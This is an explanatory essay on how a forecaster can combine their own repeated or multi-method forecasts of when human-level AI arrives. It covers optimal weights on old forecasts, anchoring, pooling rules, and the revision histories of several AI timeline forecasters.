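In the test proposed earlier, experts answer the same questions twice, without seeing their first answers, and the questions resolve within about a year. Benchmark questions should leave room for errors in both directions, so a benchmark on which models already score 90% would be a poor choice. The question wording and answer format should stay the same, or framing effects would look like noise.

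A short gap between rounds limits the effect of news on people's answers, while a longer one helps them forget their first answers. The researchers could test both by randomly assigning people to answer again after either a week or three months. They could then subtract each group's average change on each question, as *Item-Mean Surrogates* does, to remove the effect of news that moved everyone. People who react differently to the same news would still look noisy, and the difference between the two groups would show roughly how much that matters. The researchers should also compare the average of each person's two answers with the second answer, which will often be better informed.

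Measuring the noise alone would take few people. If the correlation between an expert's two answers is about 0.6, asking 160 experts the same question twice would be enough to estimate it to within about 0.1. This does not require knowing the outcome, so the question could be the date of human-level AI. A panel like the Forecasting Research Institute's is already large enough. If the correlation were 0.9, averaging an expert's own dates would be nearly pointless, while at 0.5 it could remove up to half of the error that experts do not share.

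Showing that averaging makes forecasts more accurate is harder. In the example with a three-year shared bias, a second guess reduces the squared error by 0.5 on average, but the change on a single question has a standard deviation of almost 5. The researchers would need about 740 pairs of answers to have an 80% chance of detecting this gain at the 5% significance level, compared with about 170 without the shared bias. The bias makes the gain harder to detect because squaring magnifies random differences between guesses when both are far from the truth.

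Those figures assume normally distributed errors and unrelated pairs. In practice, one person's answers resemble each other, and averaging may help on some questions and hurt on others, a weakness Fiechter found in the first experiments with a disagreeing friend. Two or three times as many pairs would be safer. Fifty experts who answer 40 questions twice would provide 2,000 pairs. At two minutes per question, each expert would spend 80 minutes on each round.

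Even then, the 40 outcomes would all come from the same year and might depend on the same burst of progress or slowdown. The researchers could estimate noise well after one year, but they would have to repeat the test for several years to learn whether experts' shared errors usually go in the same direction.

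## Should an expert average a new forecast with old ones?

An expert should usually give an old forecast much less weight than a new one, and often none. In laboratory studies, people may forget their first guess before making a second, but they learn nothing new about the question. AI forecasters publish their forecasts months apart, so an old forecast provides a second sample of their judgment but omits any news since then.

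### How much weight the old forecast deserves

Let v be the noise variance of each forecast. Let d be the variance added by what the expert has learned since the old one, meaning the average squared distance by which the news would move a forecast with no noise in it. The new forecast then has an error variance of v and the old one v + d. If the old forecast gets a weight of w and the new one gets the rest, the combined error is

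w²(v + d) + (1 − w)²v

This is smallest when w(v + d) = (1 − w)v, so the best weight on the old forecast is

w = v/(2v + d)

If v = 1 and there is no news, then d = 0 and the old forecast gets a weight of 1/2, which gives the plain average used in earlier sections. If d = 4, the old forecast gets a weight of 1/6. The expert who said 2036 in January and 2030 in June would arrive at 2033 in the first case and 2031 in the second.

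| Variance added by news (v = 1) | Best weight on the old forecast | Error of the new forecast alone | Error of the equal-weight average | Error with the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 1/12 | 1 | 3 | 0.92 |

Once the news has added more than twice as much variance as the noise, the plain average is worse than the June answer alone. Even the best weight reduces the error only slightly. In the earlier example with a shared bias of three years and a total error of 12, a weight of 1/6 on the old forecast would reduce the error by about 0.17, or 1.4%.

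The formula assumes that the noise in the two forecasts is independent and equally large, that the expert's bias has not changed, and that the new forecast fully reflects the news and is not influenced by the old one. If the new forecast is noisier, perhaps because the expert made it the day after a startling report, the old one should get more weight. With noise variances of 1 for the old forecast and 3 for the new, and d = 4, the old forecast's weight rises from 1/6 to 3/(1 + 3 + 4), or 3/8.

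Nobody knows v and d for an AI forecaster, but an expert can estimate the weight from their own noise and the usual size of their revisions. This works because the denominator of the formula, 2v + d, is the average squared difference between an old and a new forecast. If their answers vary by about four months when nothing has happened, and their revisions are typically about a year, the old forecast should get a weight of (1/3)²/1², or 1/9.

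Forecasters' views do sometimes shift with further thought alone. In a comment on the April update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, one reader gave a median of early 2031 for the full automation of AI research and placed their own views between those of Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland. After nothing more than further thought, the commenter decided they were close to Lifland after all and admitted that their views "aren't that stable on reflection".

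An expert who can identify the mistake in an old forecast should correct it and drop the old number, because averaging would keep part of the error. For example, a researcher explains in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that they had expected AI to manage easy-to-check software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's test set, but the factor now seems to be around 20.

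### Counting the old view twice

Anchoring occurs when an earlier number pulls a later estimate toward it. In the best-known demonstration, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel that stopped at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Forecasters have much more reason to trust a date they published themselves than a number from a wheel, so the date is probably harder to ignore.

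If the new forecast already relies partly on the old one, averaging them counts the old view twice. Suppose an expert's June evidence alone pointed to 2027, but the expert gave a third of the weight to their January forecast of 2036, and so forecast 2030. Averaging 2030 with 2036 gives 2033, which raises the weight on the January forecast to 2/3. With d = 4, the best weight on the January forecast was 1/6, which gives mid-2028, so averaging moved the expert's forecast in the wrong direction.

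Forecasters can also anchor on their earlier views when they build a model. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive using three methods, based on the length of task that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. The methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the forecasters chose the inputs themselves and acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, although Lifland had seen results from a simplified version.

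Changing one input can move the forecast by six months. The simplified version of the model uses the current speed-up (2 times, by Kokotajlo's estimate), the speed-up at which AI could replace all the programmers (20 times), and the time it takes for the speed-up minus 1 to double. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings. Kokotajlo assumed five months for each, which gives May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested about 3.5 months, which would give November 2027. Kokotajlo chose the longer figure partly out of respect for the opinions of Lifland and another researcher, so some of the averaging had already happened before the model ran.

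A published scenario can also keep its original date after a forecast changes. While the team was writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year, and because changing it "would be annoying".

An expert who wants to use the formula should therefore make the new forecast without looking at the old one. If that is impossible, as it may be for someone whose old forecast is well known, it is safer to use the new forecast without adjusting it.

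### Revisions that should come as a surprise

An expert who expects to raise a probability next month should raise it now. If today's forecast uses everything the expert knows, only news can change it, and the expert can't know in advance whether the news will raise or lower it. The expert's revisions should therefore average zero, and a long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that each one was too small.

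This rule applies to probabilities and needs care with dates. Suppose human-level AI has a 10% chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't arrived yet. The chance that it arrives within ten years is then 65%. If a year passes without it, the chance for the same deadline falls to 61%. Averaged over both outcomes, the forecast is still 65%, because there was a 10% chance that AI would arrive and the forecast would rise to 100% (0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 61% = 65%). But as long as AI hasn't arrived, the forecast for that deadline falls each year, and the median arrival date, always about six and a half years away, moves one year later.

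*On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (Orr, 2025) describes the reverse case, in which an unchanged forecast implies a changed belief. A train passenger predicts every minute that the trip will last 50 minutes in total. After 41 minutes, this prediction fits a belief that such trips typically take 50 minutes. After 47 minutes it fits only if they typically take 44, and after 49 minutes only if they take 32. Similarly, an expert who said 2030 in 2020 and still says 2030 today has become much more optimistic about the speed of AI, and averaging the two identical dates would hide that change.

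Before an expert averages old probabilities with new ones, they should update the old ones for the years that have passed without AGI. For example, an expert may once have given AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by 2036. If 2026 ends without AGI, the old forecast implies a (50 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 37.5%, chance by 2036.

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, developed a test of whether people update correctly. They measure the uncertainty of a probability p as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. For someone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For example, if a forecaster at 50% is equally likely to go to 80% or 20%, movement will be 0.3² = 0.09, and uncertainty will fall from 0.25 to 0.16, also by 0.09.

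A forecaster can fail the test by moving too much or too little, and the two failures call for opposite remedies. A forecaster who goes from 50% to 80%, back to 50% and up to 80% again has a total movement of 0.27 (the sum of the squared changes), while uncertainty has fallen by only 0.09. That forecaster is noisy or overreacts, and giving old forecasts some weight would help. Another who goes from 50% to 80% in 15 steps of two points has the same fall in uncertainty but a total movement of only 0.006. That forecaster updates too slowly, and averaging with old forecasts would make the problem worse.

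Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to probabilities from individual forecasters, an algorithm and markets, and found that the individuals changed their forecasts too much for the certainty they gained. This supports some averaging, at least on the short-range questions they studied. The test doesn't need the outcome, so a panel that gave a monthly probability for AGI by 2030 could be tested now. It would need many forecasters or many questions, because one person's record is mostly luck.

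Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small Steps to Accuracy*, studied how forecasters revise, using more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions from the same American tournament that Satopää and colleagues analysed. The most accurate forecasters updated often and by small amounts, while weak ones tended to confirm their first answer or to make rare, large changes. Small steps alone don't explain the difference in accuracy, since the forecasters who took them also made better first forecasts. But frequent updating keeps d small between one forecast and the next, so the old forecast is less stale. Most AI forecasters publish a date a few times a year at best.

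### Two forecasters who kept a record

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past median forecasts for AGI, with many of their reasons. Using these and the April 2026 update, we can ask whether averaging each forecast with the previous one would have improved it. AGI here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

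The true date is unknown, so the comparison uses the start of 2028 as a stand-in. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave such AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, which puts their median somewhere around then. The last column shows whether the plain average would have been closer to the start of 2028 than the new forecast was.

| Kokotajlo's forecast | Median | Reason | Average with the previous median |
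|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Inferred from a 30% chance by 2040 | – |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Inferred from a 40% chance by 2040 | Further away |
| November 2020 | 2030 | None recorded | Further away |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None recorded | Further away |
| December 2022 | 2027 | None recorded; Kokotajlo had recently joined OpenAI | Too close to call |
| February 2025 | 2028 | Lifland's argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work | Too close to call |
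| August 2025 | End of 2029 | A conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt | Closer |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* | Closer |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | Faster growth in task length, an impressive new model | Further away |

| Lifland's forecast | Median | Reason | Average with the previous median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Discounted AI researchers' views as biased towards early dates | – |
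| July 2022 | 2050 | Had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks | Further away |
| January 2024 | 2038 | Forgotten; probably GPT-4 and Cotra's revision | Further away |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner | Further away |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results of a new model, high scores on RE-Bench | Further away |
| April 2025 | 2031 | Final results of the same model | Further away |
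| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, evidence that AI had slowed programmers down | Closer |
| January 2026 | 2035 | Results of the next model | Closer |
| April 2026 | About mid-2033 | Same as Kokotajlo's | Further away |

Averaging would have made ten of the 16 revised forecasts worse and four better. It would have helped only between July 2025 and January 2026, when both forecasters moved their dates later. Both moved them earlier again in April 2026. Sometimes averaging would have made a forecast much worse, as in November 2020, when it would have changed Kokotajlo's from 2030 to 2040.

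These verdicts depend heavily on the stand-in. If AGI arrives at the start of 2035, every clear verdict on Kokotajlo's revisions from 2021 onwards reverses, and so does every verdict on Lifland's from December 2024. Some rows also compare different events, since Kokotajlo's 2030 was the date of a "point of no return". The first two medians are later guesses at what the probabilities implied.

The order of the moves is informative without any stand-in. Kokotajlo moved earlier four times, later three times, and then earlier in April, August and November 2026. Lifland moved earlier five times, later twice and earlier three times. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, a sequence of ten would have two or fewer reversals about 9% of the time. This suggests slow updating, which averaging makes worse, but the evidence is mild because the two records are not independent and median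 dates can drift for the reason given above.

Greenblatt (2025) calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the length of task AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. Greenblatt had thought much faster progress possible and was revising towards later dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland both assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months (about 167 days), roughly halfway between the two rates, until April 2026, when they cut it to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Like Todd's forecasts, theirs seem to have averaged an old trend with a new one, and the new one continued.

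In April 2025, Lifland also adjusted a model's forecast to allow for its unknown flaws, moving the date for a "superhuman coder" from December 2028 to 2030. In August 2026 he was glad he had done so. But three months later he was forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher, which must also be able to do all the programming, for 2027. If that forecast is right, a superhuman coder will exist by then, and the model's date was closer than his.

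Cotra's record is shorter. Cotra moved the median forecast from 2052 to 2040, partly because Cotra had come to think that less capable AI could transform the economy and had seen progress continue. Averaging the two dates would have given 2046. Cotra also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, and a 5% chance that AI would outdo top human experts by then. Those probabilities are for a single year, so they can't be averaged with either median.

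### After a shock

The November revision is the hardest case for the formula, because the news was both surprising and doubtful. METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had risen to 1.9 times its earlier level and guessed that about 80% of the increase came from AI. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues derived an AI-driven speed-up of about 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In August, even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

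If the news is right, a surprise of that size makes d large and leaves the August forecast almost no weight. The chart behind the 1.9 is public, but *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR considered most useful. It also reports that other assumptions about how hard the tests are give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR called the 80% a guess.

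Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are revising too quickly. He had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but grew less comfortable with it on reflection. He objects that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, but not the next step, from there to AI that outdoes experts in every field. He also objects that Anthropic's researchers may have gained speed from having more computing power for experiments. Mowshowitz thinks the revisions go in the right direction, but also worries that some people are taking them too far.

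Averaging with August's date is a clumsy way to allow for such doubts. Suppose an expert would say 2027 if METR is right and 2030 if it isn't, and gives METR a two-thirds chance of being right. Weighting the two dates by their chances gives 2028, which already accounts for the doubt. Averaging that with an August forecast of 2030 gives 2029 and counts the doubt twice. The expert would do better to estimate how likely METR is to be right and revise that estimate as evidence arrives. Two weeks after the report on Anthropic, for example, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. These results point the same way, though Kinniment and colleagues warn that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

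### Data that already exist

Metaculus records every forecast a user makes on a question, so researchers could use its data to estimate the best weight on old forecasts directly. Orr used three rounds of a Metaculus tournament that asked when the Omicron wave of COVID-19 would peak in Virginia. Orr kept 401 of the 471 predictions, from 39 of the 47 forecasters, and studied how the predicted dates shifted as the peak approached, but not whether averaging would have improved them.

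For resolved questions, a researcher could take each person's last two forecasts, find the weight on the older one that minimizes error, and see how that weight falls as the gap between them grows from days to months. This wouldn't require estimating v and d separately. The main difficulty is that people choose when to return. Half of Orr's forecasters made three predictions or fewer, while the average was about ten, so a few enthusiasts would dominate the results. Someone who returns only after reading news will also show a lot of d and very little v.

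The scoring could distort the dates as well. In *Time preference effects in forecasting*, Hoga and Lehmann (2026) point out that if forecasters are rewarded when the event happens and prefer earlier rewards, they gain by exaggerating the chance that it happens early. In their simplest example, the event has a 50% chance of happening, including a 20% chance of happening early. A forecaster who values an early reward 50% more than a later one does best by reporting about 55%. They found strong evidence of this behaviour in Metaculus tournament data. The old and new forecasts both contain this exaggeration, so no weighting of the two would remove it.

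## How should one person's several timelines be combined?

An expert with several timelines should usually average the probabilities they give for each year, not the dates. Equal weights are a sensible default, because nobody has enough resolved forecasts to justify unequal ones. Combining timelines from different methods probably removes more error than combining repeated answers to one question, but adding another person's forecast usually helps more than either.

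### Three medians from two forecasts

Suppose that in December 2026 an expert forecasts the arrival of human-level AI twice, with no real news in between, and gives medians of 4 and 19 years away. The arithmetic mean is 11.5 years, which points to mid-2038. The geometric mean, √(4 × 19), is 8.7 years, which points to 2035. The geometric mean won easily in the casino contests, but that doesn't show which mean is better for combining two answers from one person.

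The expert could also average probabilities. Suppose for simplicity that each forecast gives human-level AI the same chance of arriving in any year if it hasn't arrived already, about 16% in the first forecast and 3.6% in the second. The chance that it arrives by the start of 2030 is then about 40% in the first and 10% in the second. The linear pool, the weighted arithmetic average of the probabilities, gives 25% with equal weights.

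Another common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 40% is odds of 2/3, and 10% is odds of 1/9. Their geometric mean is √(2/27), or 0.27, which converts back to a probability of 21%. The rule uses odds because geometric means of the probabilities themselves generally don't add up to 100%. The geometric mean of 40% and 10% is 20%, and that of the opposite chances, 60% and 90%, is 73%, for a total of 93%.

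Repeating the calculation for every year gives a timeline for each rule. The table shows how many years from now each timeline reaches 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Forecast | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.6 | 4 | 13 |
| Second answer | 2.9 | 19 | 63 |
| Arithmetic mean of the two dates | 1.7 | 11.5 | 38 |
| Linear pool | 1.0 | 8.0 | 44 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3 | 8.0 | 24 |

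The two ways of pooling probabilities give the same median, as they always do with two equally weighted forecasts. Both reach 50% in the year when the two forecasts' probabilities add up to 100%. Here that is eight years from now, when the first answer gives 75% and the second 25%. With three forecasts or unequal weights, the medians can differ.

The same two answers give a median 8, 8.7 or 11.5 years away, depending on the rule used to combine them. An expert whose answers are this far apart should choose the rule before calculating the result, or they may choose whichever rule gives the date they prefer.

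### When a forecast includes "never"

A forecast has no finite mean date if it includes any chance that the event never happens. Replacing "never" with a distant year makes the mean finite, but the result then depends heavily on the year chosen. Suppose an expert gives human-level AI an 80% chance of arriving, with a mean wait of 10 years if it does, and a 20% chance of never arriving. If the expert counts "never" as 2100, the overall mean wait is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 74, or about 23 years. If they count it as the year 5000, the latest answer allowed by the old survey with the "never" box, the mean is about 600 years.

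The median doesn't need a stand-in date for "never". It is the year by which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, and it exists as long as the chance of never is below 50%. Pooling probabilities doesn't need a stand-in either. If one answer gives a 20% chance of never and the other gives 0%, the linear pool gives 10%.

The geometric mean of odds handles an answer of "never" badly, because a single 0% makes the pooled probability 0% whatever the other answer was. Even a very small probability has a large effect. If an expert gives 40% for 2030 on one day and 1% on another, the geometric mean of odds is 7.6%. If the second answer is 0.1%, it falls to 2.5%. Few people can tell whether their own probability for AI is 1% or 0.1%, yet the choice changes the result by a factor of three. The linear pool is about 20% in both cases.

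### How wide should the combined forecast be?

The rules differ most in the tails. In the table, the 10% and 90% points are 43 years apart for the linear pool, 36 for the mean of the dates and 22 for the geometric mean of odds.

The linear pool is wide because it includes the disagreement between the forecasts as well as the uncertainty within each. With equal weights, its variance is the average variance of the forecasts plus the average squared distance of their means from the pooled mean. If an expert's mean date is 2036 in one answer and 2030 in another, and each answer has a standard deviation of five years, the pooled variance is 25 + 9 = 34, so the pooled standard deviation is 5.8 years.

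Whether the forecast should include the extra 0.8 years of width depends on why the expert's answers differ. If the expert had two possible futures in mind and gave each answer as though the other future were impossible, the wider forecast is right. If a passing mood moved the whole forecast by six years, most of the extra width is noise that averaging should cancel, so averaging the dates gives a better width.

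People's ranges are usually too narrow, so some widening is likely to help. *Combining Forecasts* (Armstrong, 2001) describes experiments by the psychologist Scott Plous in which people gave 90% ranges for almanac questions. They were badly overconfident, and asking them to argue against their own forecasts did not fix this. The best method was to have three or four people work alone and then take the lowest and highest limits that any of them gave. The resulting ranges were only slightly too narrow. An expert could do the same with several of their own ranges but would probably gain less, because one person's limits resemble each other.

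### Why extremising suits crowds better

Some forecasting sites push a pooled probability towards 0% or 100%, which is called extremising. Metaculus has a formula that does this and also gives more weight to forecasters with better records, as *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* explains.

Extremising makes sense when people know different things. Suppose two people start at 50% for some event, and each then finds a separate piece of evidence that moves them to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone with both pieces of evidence would be more confident. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so together they give odds of 49/9, or a probability of about 84%.

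When one person answers 70% twice, both answers rest on the same evidence. Extremising the average to 84% counts that evidence twice. If events like this happen 70% of the time, it also makes the forecast worse, raising the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.23.

In a timeline, the same adjustment would turn a 25% chance by 2030 into 10%, and a 75% chance by some later year into 90%. This would narrow the forecast around its median even though the expert had learned nothing new about the date.

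Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast, made the opposite adjustment. His model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. According to Lifland and colleagues, Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for unknown factors. That seems better for a single forecaster, whose assumptions may all be wrong together.

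### One forecaster's recipe

AI forecasters seldom average their own repeated answers and more often combine several methods. Before 2025, one self-described non-expert published a complete procedure for combining them after about 40 hours of work. The procedure was for forecasting transformative AI, defined as AI that changes the world's course at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

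The final forecast combined an "inside view" (the forecaster's own reasoning about how AI might develop), weighted at 20%, with an "outside view" (mostly other people's forecasts), weighted at 80%.

| Ingredient | Share of the final forecast |
|---|---|
| Tom Davidson's method, partly with the forecaster's own changes | 40% |
| Cotra's method, with Cotra's numbers | 16% |
| Cotra's method, with the forecaster's numbers | 3% |
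| People with short timelines | 8% |
| People with long timelines | 8% |
| AI Impacts' 2016 survey | 8% |
| Chance that human-level AI would not transform the world | 11% |
| Own guesses in case neural networks are not enough | 6% |

Cotra estimates how much computing power it would take to train a transformative system, using the human brain and evolution as guides, and then projects when someone could afford it. Davidson ignores the technology and treats AI research as a long series of failed attempts. The simplest such formula, Laplace's rule of succession, gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures. If each year since 1956 counts as one attempt, the chance for the coming year is about 1.4%. Davidson used versions with a lower starting chance than Laplace's 50% and tried other ways of counting attempts.

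The forecaster then adjusted for suspected biases, moving the inside view three years later and half of the outside view seven years later. This gave a chance of about 5% by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 37% by 2100. Before the exercise, the forecaster's gut estimate had been 50% by about 2070, so the method moved the median later by decades.

Most of the caution came from Davidson's method and from the 57% chance, within the inside view, that human-level AI would not be transformative. A commenter found that figure very hard to believe and thought even 10% would be a stretch. The forecaster partly agreed, and acknowledged that the result depended heavily on which outside forecasts were included and how they were weighted. The numbers are now out of date, but the way of combining them is still useful because anyone who rejects one input can replace it and recalculate.

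### Models against judgments

Epoch AI did something similar as a team in its review of timelines from 2023 or earlier. Eight staff members weighted five models by how likely they thought each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially right. The table shows the average weights and each model's forecast for transformative or general AI.

| Model | What it projects | Weight | Chance by 2050 | Median |
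|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Affordable computing power | 0.50 | 47% | 2052 |
| Davidson | A long run of failed attempts | 0.28 | 11% | After 2100 |
| Phase transitions | How often the economy has jumped to faster growth | 0.16 | 8% | After 2100 |
| Whole brain emulation | When computers could simulate a human brain | 0.03 | 25% | 2064 |
| Insights | The pace of major discoveries in AI | 0.03 | 8% | After 3000 |
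| Linear pool | | | 27% | 2089 |

Averaging the medians would not have worked, because one of them is more than nine centuries later than the other dates in the debate. Even the pooled median is sensitive to small changes in probability. The pooled chance rises from 27% in 2050 to 54% in 2100, or about half a percentage point a year, so a change of five points moves the median by roughly nine years.

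The differences between staff members' weights had a larger effect than that. One person gave Cotra's model a weight of 0.83 and another gave it 0.14. Applied to the table's chances for the same five models, the first person's weights give about a 41% chance by 2050 and the second's give about 16%.

The team also weighted five judgment-based forecasts, which came from the AI Impacts survey, Metaculus, the forecasting group Samotsvety, Cotra and the writer Holden Karnofsky. Pooling them with the geometric mean of odds gave a median of 2045, 44 years earlier than the models' median. The pooling rule hardly mattered for the judgments because they were fairly close together. A linear pool of the five probabilities by 2050 gives 57%, the same as Epoch AI's figure.

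Epoch AI used different rules to combine model-based and judgment-based forecasts, and its reason also applies to one person's timelines. Each model's forecast depends on its own assumptions, so the overall chance of AI is an average of the models' forecasts, weighted by the probability that each model's assumptions are right. This is called a linear pool. A judgment-based forecast already takes everything into account, so its probability doesn't depend on one set of assumptions being true.

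An expert with one timeline for a world where METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic is right and another for a world where it is wrong should therefore combine them with a linear pool, weighting each by the probability of its world. For two overall judgments made on different days, the theory doesn't show which method is best. The linear pool is less sensitive to mistakes, because one careless answer near 0% can't dominate the result.

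Epoch AI's reasoning doesn't allow for all five models being wrong, though, because their weights add up to 1. It also overlooks that more than one could be partly right. An expert who combines their own scenarios can avoid the first problem by adding a "something else" scenario with a very wide spread of dates.

### Combining methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasters have narrower targets and newer data. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) used two methods to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive. One extended the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. The other estimated when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, a test of machine learning research, and added the time needed to get from there to real work at a leading company. The forecasters then made a separate "all-things-considered" forecast, which also allowed for geopolitics and the economy.

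In April 2025, Lifland's median was 2027 by the first method and 2028 by the second. A month later, a round of corrections to the first method moved its median to 2029 and its 80% range from 2025–2039 to 2026–2052. The median shifted by two years, twice the original gap between the two methods.

The team later tried a third approach, extrapolating revenue, in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The revenue of frontier AI companies was about $20 billion and growing about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's economic output, around the end of 2031. The forecasters gave this extrapolation some weight but warned that revenue trends change all the time.

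By August 2026 revenue was one of three methods in the model, alongside task length and the speed-up that AI gives programmers. Each forecaster chose weights for the methods, and the model combined the results in a linear pool, which AI Futures Project calls a "weighted mixture". The speed-up got the most weight. Its advantage is that the forecasters have a fairly clear idea of how large it must be before a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI, while they are much less sure what task length or revenue would correspond to that point. However, task length is easier to measure than the speed-up, and both are closer to coding ability than revenue is.

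The close agreement between the three methods, which made Kokotajlo more confident, is weaker evidence than it looks. Each method mainly sets how capable AI must be to count as an Automated Coder, and the same model then projects when AI will get there. If that model overestimates how fast computing power or algorithms improve, all three dates will be too early. Halstead also pointed out that the input data were rough and nobody had updated them since December.

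The overlap can be just as large when a person borrows someone else's forecast. In an older online discussion, one forecaster gave 25% of the weight to a scenario of their own where existing techniques lead to AGI, 60% to another person's forecast, and 15% to AGI arriving after 2100 or never. The median moved from 2046 to 2040. The forecaster then realised that the borrowed forecast probably included that scenario already, so the mixture may have counted it twice.

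### Do methods differ more than repeated guesses?

Nobody has compared averaging AI timelines from different methods with averaging repeated timelines from one method, but there is good reason to expect different methods to work better. A flaw in one method affects every answer it produces, while a different method can have a different flaw.

In the example with a shared bias of three years, one guess has a mean squared error of 12, made up of 9 for the shared bias, 2 for personal bias and 1 for noise. Suppose half of the personal bias comes from the method and the other half stays the same whichever method the person uses. An expert who averages forecasts from several methods can then cancel part of the bias that comes from the method and part of the noise.

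| Forecasts averaged | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| One answer | 12 |
| Two answers by the same method | 11.5 |
| One answer by each of two methods | 11 |
| One answer by each of four methods | 10.5 |
| One answer each from two people | 10.5 |

Under these assumptions, switching methods helps twice as much as repeating one, but an expert needs four methods to match the benefit of adding a second person. The even split of personal bias is only a guess. If the expert's optimism affects every input, nearly all of the personal bias will carry over from one method to the next, and switching will help less.

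The closest evidence matches the order in the table. Winkler and Clemen (2004), in *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods*, studied people's estimates of correlations, which measure how strongly two quantities go together. They averaged one expert's estimates from different methods, estimates from different experts, and both. Each kind of averaging improved accuracy, with smaller gains for each extra method or expert, but adding experts generally helped much more than adding methods. The best results came from averaging only the estimates of experts who did particularly well individually. Estimating a correlation is very different from forecasting when human-level AI will arrive, but a forecaster faces the same choice between adding methods and adding experts.

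*Why Are Experts Correlated?* reports that adding judges typically improves a combined judgment faster than adding cues, the pieces of information that each judge uses. An expert who looks at one more benchmark adds a cue.

Combining methods helps most when they are really different. Armstrong describes a study of company earnings forecasts in which combining two sets of analysts' judgments cut the average error by 0.6%, combining two ways of extending past trends cut it by 2.1%, and combining a judgment with a trend cut it by 5.2%. A group of economists also found larger gains from combining forecasts based on different economic assumptions than from combining forecasts based on similar ones.

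This suggests that an expert shouldn't count three trend lines fitted to METR's data as three methods. Thinking of similar cases, the Fermian strategy that helped some people estimate facts about animals, would differ more from those trends. For timelines, the expert might consider how long earlier technologies took to replace the workers they competed with.

A large difference between two dates isn't enough to make averaging them useful. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a paper on groups of language models, defines useful diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than spread among the estimates alone.

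### Choosing the weights

Across 30 comparisons that Armstrong collected, equally weighted combinations reduced forecast error by an average of 12.5% compared with the typical single forecast, with a range of 3% to 24%. These gains are larger than those from repeating one's own answers, especially since most of the comparisons measured absolute error, which shows smaller percentage reductions than squared error. Most also combined forecasts from different people or organisations, so they are an optimistic guide to what one person can gain. Only a few covered forecasts of several years.

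Combining forecasts often helped more at longer horizons. In one set of monthly series, combining two methods cut the error by 4.1% for forecasts nine months ahead and by 10.1% for forecasts 18 months ahead. In a study of consumer products, combining reduced the average error of forecasts five years ahead from 45.8% to 38.3%. Forecasters also have the least idea which method is best when the horizon is long.

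People have generally done poorly at choosing their own weights without feedback. Armstrong cites a laboratory study in which people combined forecasts from four forecasters. Their chosen weights did worse than equal weights when they had poor information about each forecaster's accuracy, and better when they had good information. In another study, 35 people forecast 68 data series from tables and from graphs, then combined the two kinds of forecast by judgment. This took longer than combining them mechanically and was less accurate.

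Forecasters of AI timelines are in the first situation, since no method yet has a track record of predicting when human-level AI will arrive. For subjects that people feel strongly about, Armstrong advises fixing the weights before seeing the forecasts. An expert can do this by writing down a weight for each method before working out the dates. Unequal weights are still reasonable when there is a specific reason for them, such as the inflated variance of an old forecast or a known error in a method.

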